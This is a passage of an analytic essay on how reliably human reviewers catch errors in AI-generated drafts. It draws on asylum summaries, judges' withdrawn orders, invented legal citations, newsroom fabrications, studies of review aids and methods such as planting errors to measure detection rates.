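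Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to verify the tool's output against the original. Norris replies that caseworkers must read all the evidence, but they can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Reading the transcript is still the best protection in this workflow, since there is no other way to learn what the summary left out.

But the time savings raise some doubt about how thoroughly caseworkers read. By their own records, they reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster with the tool, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That is mostly right, because reading a summary and then the whole transcript at the usual pace takes longer than reading the transcript alone. But people may also read faster when they already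 know what a case is about, and caseworkers described the summary as a refresher. The recorded times don't show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped parts. Faster reading is also risky, because someone who expects a certain story may miss a detail that doesn't fit it.

Suppose a woman says in her written statement and again in her interview that the police detained her in 2019 and 2021, but the interview summary mentions only 2021. A caseworker who relies on the summary may conclude that she changed her story, which would count against her. She could quickly correct the error if someone showed her the summary.

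Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth and Alsherif and Deen report that claimants never see the summary or learn that one exists. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department doesn't release details of its processes or tools to claimants and that introducing AI hadn't changed this. A legal opinion behind Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* concluded that failing to inform applicants is probably illegal.

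The Home Office says the software assists caseworkers and cannot decide a claim, which Norris described as the "human in the loop" principle. Norris also told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods. In the pilot, researchers interviewed 11 caseworkers, none of whom thought the summary had influenced their decisions.

This is a good reply to the objection that software decides asylum claims. The critics' more serious worry is that a caseworker who has read a faulty summary may misunderstand the case when deciding it. The interviews do little to settle that, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the experiment with AI summaries and user reviews showed.

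Outsiders have had trouble investigating further. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, allowed the department to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. Specialists have stopped testing the search tool, so it now gets even less scrutiny than the summaries.

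Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and took 29% longer on average between interview and decision. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed the work. But the 23 minutes saved per transcript haven't produced a visible overall improvement.

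### Two withdrawn court orders

The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* describes how two US federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools, and Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the orders misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't part of the case, and attributed made-up quotations to defendants.

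Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to combine public information from the case file for a draft. Draft opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. Neals wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, and blamed "human error" for the draft's release. TribLive reports that neither ruling had gone through the chambers' usual review.

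These incidents therefore aren't evidence about how many errors the judges' reviewers catch, because the reviewers never got the chance. They are evidence that a review process needs a second number besides its detection rate, namely how often people skip it. Let k be the share of drafts that go out without review. If those drafts are as likely as the others to contain an error, the residual error rate becomes

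p(1 − (1 − k)d)

If 4% of drafts contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, letting a tenth of drafts skip review raises the share of drafts released with errors from 1.6% to 1.8%. If reviewers catch 95%, the share rises from 0.2% to almost 0.6%. Exceptions therefore add more errors in an organization with a careful review process. The real effect may be larger, because people are most tempted to skip review when they are in a hurry, and hurried drafts probably contain more errors.

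Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft opinion, order and memo, and staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final draft, according to Capitol Releases. The chambers already had several levels of review when the faulty order went out, and a second review would have helped only if someone had carried it out. The printouts seem more useful because a missing printout shows that a step was skipped, and a clerk who tries to print an invented case will discover that it doesn't exist. But printed cases won't reveal a misquoted statute or a remark that a defendant never made, so someone also has to compare the draft with the statute and the case file.

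Neals had already banned AI for legal research and drafting, but only verbally. FedScoop reports that Neals has since put the ban in writing and introduced a review with several levels. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but someone willing to hide their use of ChatGPT can still ignore it, so the review matters more. The ban goes further than the interim guidance for federal courts, which permits judges and their staff to use AI and experiment with it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

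Grassley also asked both judges to restore the original orders to the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. These faulty orders are as useful for studying review as the original drafts of AI-written police reports.

The litigants could find these errors because they had a copy of the order and knew the case. A defendant can tell that a quotation is false, and has a lawyer with good reason to read closely. Asylum claimants know their own stories just as well but don't get the summary. Most known incidents will therefore come from places where a well-informed person can read the text, so a lack of complaints elsewhere is poor evidence that the text is accurate.

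### Citations to cases that don't exist

Lawyers have also submitted material that AI invented, despite their duty to verify what they file. *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, an article from Gatehouse Chambers, a group of London barristers, discusses a 2026 decision by the UK tribunal for immigration and asylum appeals about AI hallucinations and the supervision of legal staff. It also mentions a matter involving an insolvency rule that doesn't exist. The article warns that relying too heavily on AI is dangerous even at large firms with systems designed for legal work, and that small firms run greater risks when they use free online tools.

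Invented citations are among the easiest errors to check for. The reviewer searches a legal database for the case name and sees whether it is there. This takes no judgment or knowledge of the client, and software can do much of it.

Invented citations still get through because reviewers can detect them only by looking them up. A legal citation follows a fixed format, and a language model can easily produce one with two plausible parties, a real court and a page number. Reviewers can't tell from the text which ones to look up, and a brief with 40 citations takes two hours to check at three minutes per citation.

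Supervisors may also treat a citation as evidence that someone has at least opened the case. That used to be reasonable, because lawyers who did their own research usually had to find a case before they could cite it. A language model can write a citation without anyone having opened the case, so a partner who skims a junior colleague's brief as they did ten years ago may be relying on research that nobody did.

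A citation can also be false when the case is real but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Reviewers can't catch this just by looking up the name or printing the case; they have to read the relevant passage. As more legal software retrieves cases from a database instead of generating their names, this type of error will probably make up a larger share of those that remain. Reviewers who check only whether a case exists would then miss most of the remaining errors.

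### Quotations and false authors in newsrooms

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI mishaps in Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In one case, *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him.

A summary of a politician's views can be accurate and still be false as a quotation. If this summary roughly matched Poilievre's views, an editor who knew Canadian politics well would have had no reason to question it. Finding the error required comparing the words with a recording, a transcript or an earlier report. Either nobody did this, or somebody compared them with the AI's output and mistook it for the source. The second mistake is easy to make when a tool shows search results and its own summary on the same screen. The quotations that AI invented at Fjell-Ljom were easier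 to spot because the minutes contained no quotations.

The *Mississippi Free Press*, a nonprofit news outlet, published an AI-written opinion column under the name of an author who didn't exist. The outlet said the writer hadn't seemed suspicious until they sent an invoice with a different name. *Wired* had exposed a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before.

An opinion column isn't drawn from a single record, so the editors had no source to compare it with. They could judge only whether the argument made sense and the writing was good enough, and a competent language model meets both standards. The problem came to light because the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. An editor could have found it sooner by checking the writer's identity before accepting the column, without reading the column more carefully.

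Other entries involve no known factual error. *Crikey*, an Australian news site, removed a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, which its rules forbid. The list can help explain how checks fail, but its length doesn't measure how many false statements editors approved. Tobitt also notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication, and newsrooms have little reason to announce those successes.

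### What a count of failures leaves out

Suppose that reviewers check N texts and that only a share v of the errors they miss ever become public. With p for the share of faulty drafts and d for the detection rate, as before, the number of known failures is

N · p · (1 − d) · v

The same number of failures can come from very different reviewers, as these invented newsrooms show.

| | Texts reviewed | Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Missed errors that become public | Known failures |
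|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom A | 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 30% | 30 |
| Newsroom B | 10,000 | 1% | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Newsroom C | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 5% | 30 |

A newsroom with excellent reviewers could have the same number of reported errors as one whose reviewers catch almost nothing, or one whose reviewers miss most errors but whose readers rarely notice. A rising count is also ambiguous, because reviewers may have become careless, more people may be using AI, or more people may be looking for its mistakes.

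Incidents reveal some of the errors reviewers missed and almost none of the ones they caught. The Home Office's sample is better in that it has a known number of texts, but it measures how often the summaries are faulty, not how often caseworkers notice. The department could learn something about the caseworkers by checking, for each of the 45 failed summaries that contained an error, whether the error ended up in the decision.

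## Tools that help a reviewer find errors

Software can show a reviewer where in the source to look, break the draft into single statements, or flag the doubtful ones. An organization can also train reviewers, warn them, or make them read the source before they see the draft. Researchers have tested most of these aids, but more often on scientific papers, puzzles, or product reviews than on patient charts.

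### Provenance links

A provenance link connects a statement in the draft to the passage of the source that supports it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a version for medical notes. The summary and the note appear side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the note. GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into short claims, then matches each claim to a passage. Because the matching happens after the summary is written, a link leads to a passage that resembles the claim, which isn't necessarily the one the model used. Medical experts checked 159 links and found 129 correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

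*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes software that extracts data from scientific papers and scores how closely each entry resembles the wording of the source. This score can expose an entry with no counterpart in the source, but it is poor at detecting wrong doses because "furosemide 80 mg daily" and "furosemide 40 mg daily", for example, differ in only one of 22 characters.

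Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their links with 20 people, mostly from a university's patient and family advisory council, who answered questions about medical notes. The summaries of the notes contained real GPT-4 errors, and each question was about a point on which the summary and the note disagreed. People answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. The links also reduced the time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8, but people were no more confident in their answers.

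The gain would probably be smaller for a whole discharge summary, because the experiment's questions directed people to the part with the error. A doctor reviewing a draft has no such hint and has to decide which links to follow. The experiment was also small, with 40 answers in each condition.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found in *HoT* that highlights linking an answer to its source can also make people miss errors. They asked 63 students to judge AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Some students saw colored highlights that connected facts in the answer to facts in the question. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised the share of correct answers that students recognized from 79% to 84%. But they lowered the share of wrong answers that students recognized from 72% to 55%.

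Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because most AI answers are right. By their figures, this holds if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to approving a good text and stopping a bad one. For someone deciding whether to release a text, the share of errors missed matters more, and it rose from 28% to 45%.

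The two experiments probably had different results because they used different kinds of errors. In the medical notes, the linked passage often contradicted the summary, so anyone who followed the link could see the mistake. In an arithmetic answer, every number can be copied correctly and the total can still be wrong, and highlights on the correct numbers make it look as if someone has checked the answer. Similarly, a discharge summary could link to accurate blood results but draw the wrong conclusion from them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a related finding from five studies with 731 people: AI explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

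*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and shortened their editing time. These results don't show whether highlighting helps reviewers find errors, because the experts could have been checking more efficiently or checking less.

Links can't show an omission, because there is no statement in the draft to link from. Kambhamettu and colleagues partly solve this by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. Anything left unhighlighted is missing from the summary, but most of it should be, which makes the real omissions harder to find. For an average hospital stay in Lin and colleagues' study, even a good summary would leave roughly 370 sentences unhighlighted. The legal deposition tool is more practical here because it breaks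 the testimony into individual facts and matches them to the summaries. A reviewer can go through a list of facts much faster than a transcript, but this only works if the list is complete.

### Approving one sentence at a time

A system can have the reviewer accept, correct or delete each statement before moving on, instead of signing once at the end. This should counter averaging bias, because the reviewer no longer judges a false sentence together with nine good ones.

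The clearest evidence that checking every line works comes from AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts that contained a defect, with a limit on how many lines it could look up. It caught no defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. A random first lookup would have found only 15%, so the model was good at choosing where to look, but it still missed about half of the defects with three lookups. The experiment used 25 drafts at each limit, and human reviewers, unlike a model, may lose attention as they check more lines.

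People are less reliable, even when they check one sentence at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to judge whether single AI-written sentences were accurate, using web searches. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. Participants rated about 25 sentences an hour, and at that pace a 29-sentence consultation note would take 69 minutes. Checking a chart should be quicker than searching the web, but doing it carefully is still slow. The medical experts who piloted corrections for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically spent 10 to 25 minutes on a 150-word summary, its links and a 300-word source.

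None of these experiments had a comparison group that approved whole texts, so they don't show how much splitting a draft into sentences improves detection.

Detailed checking can also produce false alarms. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a test in which people had to mark the exact passages of summaries that contained errors. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. A hospital reviewer who did this would create omissions by deleting true statements from the draft. Links to the source could help by making true statements easier to confirm.

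Approving each sentence does not reveal existing omissions. It may even distract the reviewer from them, because someone who has approved 29 sentences in a row has good reason to feel that the review is complete.

### Automated flags

Automated checkers compare the draft with the source, or look for contradictions within the draft, and mark statements that may be wrong. Most are language models instructed to look for errors. Researchers test them by inserting errors and counting how many the checkers find.

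Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a table of information that a researcher had extracted from them. They inserted 39 errors into the table, and the model found two. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed whole columns and rows that they had swapped. It also approved three of the four random sentences they had inserted and gave false page numbers for two. A false page number is worse than no check, because a busy reviewer will probably take it as proof that the sentence is in the source.

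That test dates from autumn 2024, and the researchers deliberately used simple instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models on manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models found 12.1% of 145 inserted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the text. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

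Newer models do far better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested them on psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used astrophysics and machine learning papers, and also tested their own checker, Skepthical, which combines several models.

| Material | Checker | Errors inserted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extracted from ten documents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39 | 5% |
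| Conference manuscripts | Two older open models, ordinary review | 145 | 12% |
| The same manuscripts | The same models, told to cross-check | 145 | 22% |
| Psychology papers | GPT-5.5, the best of the systems tested | 100 | 71% |
| Astrophysics papers | Skepthical, the best of the systems tested | 177 | 71% |
| Machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5, the best of the systems tested | 180 | 81% |

The choice of model matters. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Access to the source also matters. Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, found 46.7% of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature already. No model has seen a patient's chart in advance, so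 a medical checker would probably need to read the source even more.

Different models miss different errors, so combining them helps. Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors, while running the same model several times found no more errors than running it once. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures.

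Those systems had only the altered papers. A checker that also has the source could in principle compare the two versions, but Litvak cites an earlier test in which models were bad at finding deleted passages even with both. Lin and colleagues' detection software for hospital notes was more useful, since clinicians confirmed more than half of the omissions it listed.

Reviewers also have to deal with false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in the ten psychology papers but made 512 comments, about seven for each error caught. Litvak didn't check the other comments, so some may have been about genuine flaws. On Zubeldia and colleagues' clean papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Results were worse in a medical test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 606 flags, of which 284 were true hallucinations,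 235 were the checker's own mistakes, and the rest were differences between guidelines or between versions of one. Reviewers may reasonably start to ignore flags if every second one is wrong.

### Working with flags

Flags can help reviewers find more issues in less time. In *FactReview* (2026), people reviewing 36 papers found an average of 5.6 issues per paper on their own and 9.4 with an AI checker's report, in 74% less time. These averages don't show what share of all the issues reviewers caught, or whether they found any that the report had not already pointed out.

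A reviewer who reads only the flagged statements will miss errors elsewhere. *PremiseCheck* (2026) simulates this with peer-review comments, 4.8% of which contained a factual error. A reviewer who read only the three most suspicious comments on each paper would find an error for only 40% of the papers whose comments contained one.

People could still look for unflagged errors, but they may overlook them once a checker is doing part of the work, as the students with the flight computer did. Jain and colleagues found something similar with text. When the AI's verdict on a sentence was wrong, people who saw it with its evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. The wrong verdicts could include false alarms as well as missed errors, so this is only indirect evidence about whether people miss unflagged errors.

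Whether flags help overall depends on how many errors they cover. If the checker flags a share c of the errors, and reviewers correct a share f of the flagged ones and a share u of the others, the detection rate is

d = c·f + (1 − c)·u

A checking tool that rarely flags omissions could make them more common in released texts, even while reducing the total number of errors. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 60% of substitutions and 30% of omissions. If a tool flags 70% of substitutions and reviewers correct 90% of the flagged ones, they catch at least 63% of all substitutions, even if they miss every unflagged one. If the tool flags only 10% of omissions and reviewers again correct 90% of the flagged ones, they must also catch about 23% of the unflagged omissions to do as well as they did alone.

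Showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict can limit this harm. Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was low. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. They did better than the unaided group when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.

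When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, people had become better at the task with practice and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Jain and colleagues also tried sending people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Combining the AI's high-confidence verdicts with majority votes from people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This saves a lot of work, but nobody checks the other 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences. The published accuracies imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of those, or about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

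### Reading the source first

A system can hide the draft until the reviewer has opened the source, waited a set time or written down an answer. For a discharge summary, a doctor might have to list the points the family must know before seeing the software's draft. Writing the list first is the most promising aid for catching omissions, because the doctor can then compare the list with the draft. A doctor who has just written "no ibuprofen" is likely to notice that the draft doesn't mention it.

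The best-known experiment on such forced steps is *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some immediately saw a suggestion and explanation from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. A comparison group had no AI.

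| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, without reducing overall accuracy. But people with no AI did much better on the same questions, and the forced steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. The three kinds of forced step didn't differ significantly.

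Users found the forced versions more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. An organization that chooses its review software by asking users which version they prefer could end up with the less safe one.

In *First Impressions*, AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when they saw the summary before the reviews, which supports reading the source first. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forced step did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent.

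In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 70 doctors working on difficult diagnoses. They compared doctors who wrote their own answer before consulting an AI with doctors who could use it from the start. Those who answered first scored 82% and the others scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer on cases that took about 11 minutes, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't always followed the instructions, the time difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant.

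The AI in that trial was very good, so being influenced by it did little harm, and the trial doesn't show whether answering first protects doctors from a faulty draft. Doctors gave the AI their own answers along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that these answers influenced its analysis, which was meant to be independent. A reviewer's list of key points should therefore stay hidden from the software that writes the draft, or the draft will omit the same points as the list.

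The task people do before seeing a draft also affects how much they rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people answer questions about an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Users thought it was more helpful to imagine what would happen if a step changed. Doing both exercises was no better than answering the questions about assumptions alone.

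None of these experiments measured whether writing key points first helps people notice omissions in a draft. A rough estimate from the Korean study of emergency notes is that doctors could have caught at most about 40% of the omissions by comparing their own notes with the drafts, because the rest would have been missing from both.

### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add, which may be why they are so common. Jain and colleagues placed warnings in several parts of the screen that the AI's evidence could be misleading and its rating wrong, but people still relied too much on wrong verdicts. Every version with AI help carried the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether they helped, only that they weren't enough. This fits the earlier experiments in which a message about AI misinformation lowered trust without reducing its influence.

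A training course can make reviewers much more skeptical without helping them catch more errors, so greater skepticism does not by itself show better checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates experiments that measure skepticism from those that measure whether people verify information or rely on it.

Specific instructions seem more promising than general ones. Spearing and colleagues found that actively monitoring a police report for false details largely protected people's memory of an incident. A hospital could similarly tell doctors that its software often expands abbreviations wrongly, and ask them to check each expansion. This seems worth testing, because doctors in the pediatric trial missed most of these errors.

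Practice probably helps too. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters' accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, a larger gain than any form of AI help gave them. But this wasn't a randomized test of training, and the better raters may have been more likely to come back. Hospital reviewers also seldom learn which errors they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

The table below includes only effects measured on people. A blank means none of these studies measured the effect. None of the figures is a detection rate for omissions.

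| Aid | Errors it could help with | Measured effect | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance links | Unsupported additions, substitutions | Correct answers about faulty summaries rose from 12.5% to 70%; in another test, recognition of wrong answers fell from 72% to 55% | 1.1 minutes less per question; 15 seconds less per answer |
| Sentence-by-sentence approval | Unsupported additions, substitutions | | |
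| Automated flags | Mostly unsupported additions and substitutions | Issues found per paper rose from 5.6 to 9.4 | 74% less |
| AI evidence without a verdict | Unsupported additions, substitutions | Correct verdicts on difficult sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, but not among practiced raters | |
| Forced step before seeing the AI's answer | All three kinds, if the reviewer lists key points | Correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 27%; no significant difference in a trial of diagnosis | 57 seconds more per diagnosis, not significant |
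| General warnings | | Misleading text influenced reasoning about as much as before | |
| Monitoring for errors | Substitutions | False details did much less harm to memory | |
| Practice | Unsupported additions, substitutions | Correct verdicts rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, without a control group | |

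## Measuring how many errors a review catches

The number of words a reviewer changes is poor evidence of safety, although software can count it easily. Suppose the draft of the heart patient's discharge summary lists furosemide at 80 mg, twice the right dose. One doctor rewrites half of the summary but leaves the dose as it is, while another corrects only the dose. The first doctor would have the higher count even though the patient would be given too much furosemide.

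Guo and colleagues counted 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in their 200 edited scribe notes. Some changed a dose, while others turned "pain" into "myalgia" or added that it had been a pleasure to see the patient. The researchers had no recordings of the consultations and didn't check whether the drafts, the edits or the finished notes were correct. A doctor's change from "due to" to "likely due to" could therefore have corrected an error, introduced one or made no real difference.

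Changes in how often reviewers edit drafts are also hard to interpret. If doctors make half as many edits after a software update, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may be checking them less carefully.

### Comparing the draft, the released text and the source

A better audit needs the untouched draft, the released text and the source. An auditor who took no part in the review goes through the source and lists the errors in the draft, then checks which of them are still in the released text and whether the reviewer added any. If the draft had E errors, R of them remain and the reviewer introduced N new ones, then

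detection rate = (E − R) / E

and the released text contains R + N errors.

Comparing only the error totals before and after review hides any errors introduced during review. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, serious errors fell from 41 to 21 at signature, a net drop of 49%. If the doctors had fixed 25 errors and introduced 5 new ones, their detection rate would have been 61%.

Establishing what the source contains is the laborious part. Zhou and colleagues played each recording repeatedly at different speeds, and consulted the patient's medication list when a drug order was hard to hear. An audit can't count omissions without this work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting, where finding a missing precedent means doing the research again.

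The same paper argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgment about one doesn't carry over to another. This is true of any single brief, but a hospital that releases thousands of summaries from the same software can check a sample to estimate how often they are wrong. That estimate doesn't guarantee that an individual patient's summary is correct.

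Auditors miss errors too. If they miss the same share of corrected and uncorrected errors, the estimated detection rate stays about right, because both counts shrink in proportion. But they probably miss the same difficult errors that the reviewer missed, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose a draft has 100 errors and the reviewer fixes 60. If the auditor notices 54 of those 60 but only 24 of the remaining 40, the estimated rate is 54/78, or 69%, when the true rate is 60%. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that auditors check finished work without knowing whether AI helped produce it, so that their opinions of AI don't affect the count.

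The number of errors an audit finds can depend even more on how an error is defined than on the auditor's skill. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. The models flagged 13,678 possible errors. After a filter for importance, two other AI reviewers tried to refute each one that remained, and 618 survived. Of the notes, 31.3% had at least one of these errors. Two of the scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that described physical examinations, in one case after the clinician had said aloud that they couldn't examine the patient.

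The researchers then rechecked a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction and left everything else unchanged. The reviewing model accepted 79.0% of candidates as errors, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes counted as faulty. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to the strict reviewer changed the result by only one percentage point.

Two clinicians confirmed 32 of the 33 surviving errors they checked. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real failures, so the strict standard missed some errors that doctors would count. An organization has to define errors in writing before the audit and apply the same definition to drafts and released texts. Otherwise, a change in marking could be mistaken for a change in how many errors reviewers catch.

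Even a well-run audit needs many drafts when errors are rare. If 4% of drafts contain one error each, an auditor has to check about 1,250 drafts to collect 50 errors. An estimated detection rate of 60% based on those 50 errors still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

### Planting errors on purpose

Planting errors is quicker, because the organization already knows where they are. Suppose someone puts 20 errors into a batch of drafts, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real ones. They caught 60% of the planted errors. If they also caught 60% of the real ones, there were 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 remain. In general, if reviewers find k of n planted errors and r real ones,

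estimated real errors = r × n / k

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%, which corresponds to between 12 and 23 real errors.

The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Absurd sentences like Draft One's squirrels are easier to find than real errors. If reviewers remove all 20 squirrels and find the same 9 real errors, the formula gives a detection rate of 100% and no remaining errors, although 6 are still there.

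Planted errors can be too easy to catch even when they aren't absurd. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors for psychology papers because AI models found them so readily. The harder set included deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measurement. In the financial briefs of *Counting the Bandages*, some wrong figures were copied from another company, which left the same number in the draft twice. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.

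*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares real and planted errors in code for computer chips. Twelve AI reviewers checked each of 42 designs twice, once with a real bug written by a language model and once with a planted bug. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. One explanation is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks right. The same probably applies to summaries, where a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them.

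*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for software that answers questions from a database. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, while the overall system held back only 43.7% of answers with real errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the system already held back about a third or more of the correct answers before anyone planted errors in them. Both experiments tested automated reviewers, so the size of the gap for human reviewers is unknown.

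The mix of planted errors also has to be realistic. Litvak spread them evenly over many categories without knowing how common each one is in real papers. A hospital that plants only wrong doses can't tell how many omissions its reviewers catch. To measure that, it has to delete facts that the recipient needs from drafts and calculate the detection rate for omissions separately. The best errors to plant are probably real ones from earlier audits, such as the abbreviations that doctors missed in the pediatric trial, adapted to fit new drafts.

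### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have the closest established practice. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of some passengers' bags. When a screener raises an alarm, the system immediately shows whether it was for a projected threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports, applying EU rules, require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

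Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images for realism. After correcting for the larger share of missed threats in the sample, they estimated that 34% of images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. For example, a threat might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag.

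If screeners caught all the unrealistic threats, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught 82% of the realistic ones. That is still high, and Riz à Porta and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system serves its purpose. But even realistic projections come from a library of known threats, so the hit rate may not hold for weapons disguised in new ways.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this effect in baggage images. If 4% of a hospital's drafts contain a real error and someone plants one in another 20%, faulty drafts become six times as common, and reviewers will probably look harder.

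Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this with students who searched for rare letters on a screen (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). In some rounds, the researchers added displays that always contained a target and afterwards showed the students where it was. In one experiment, this raised the share of targets that students found in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

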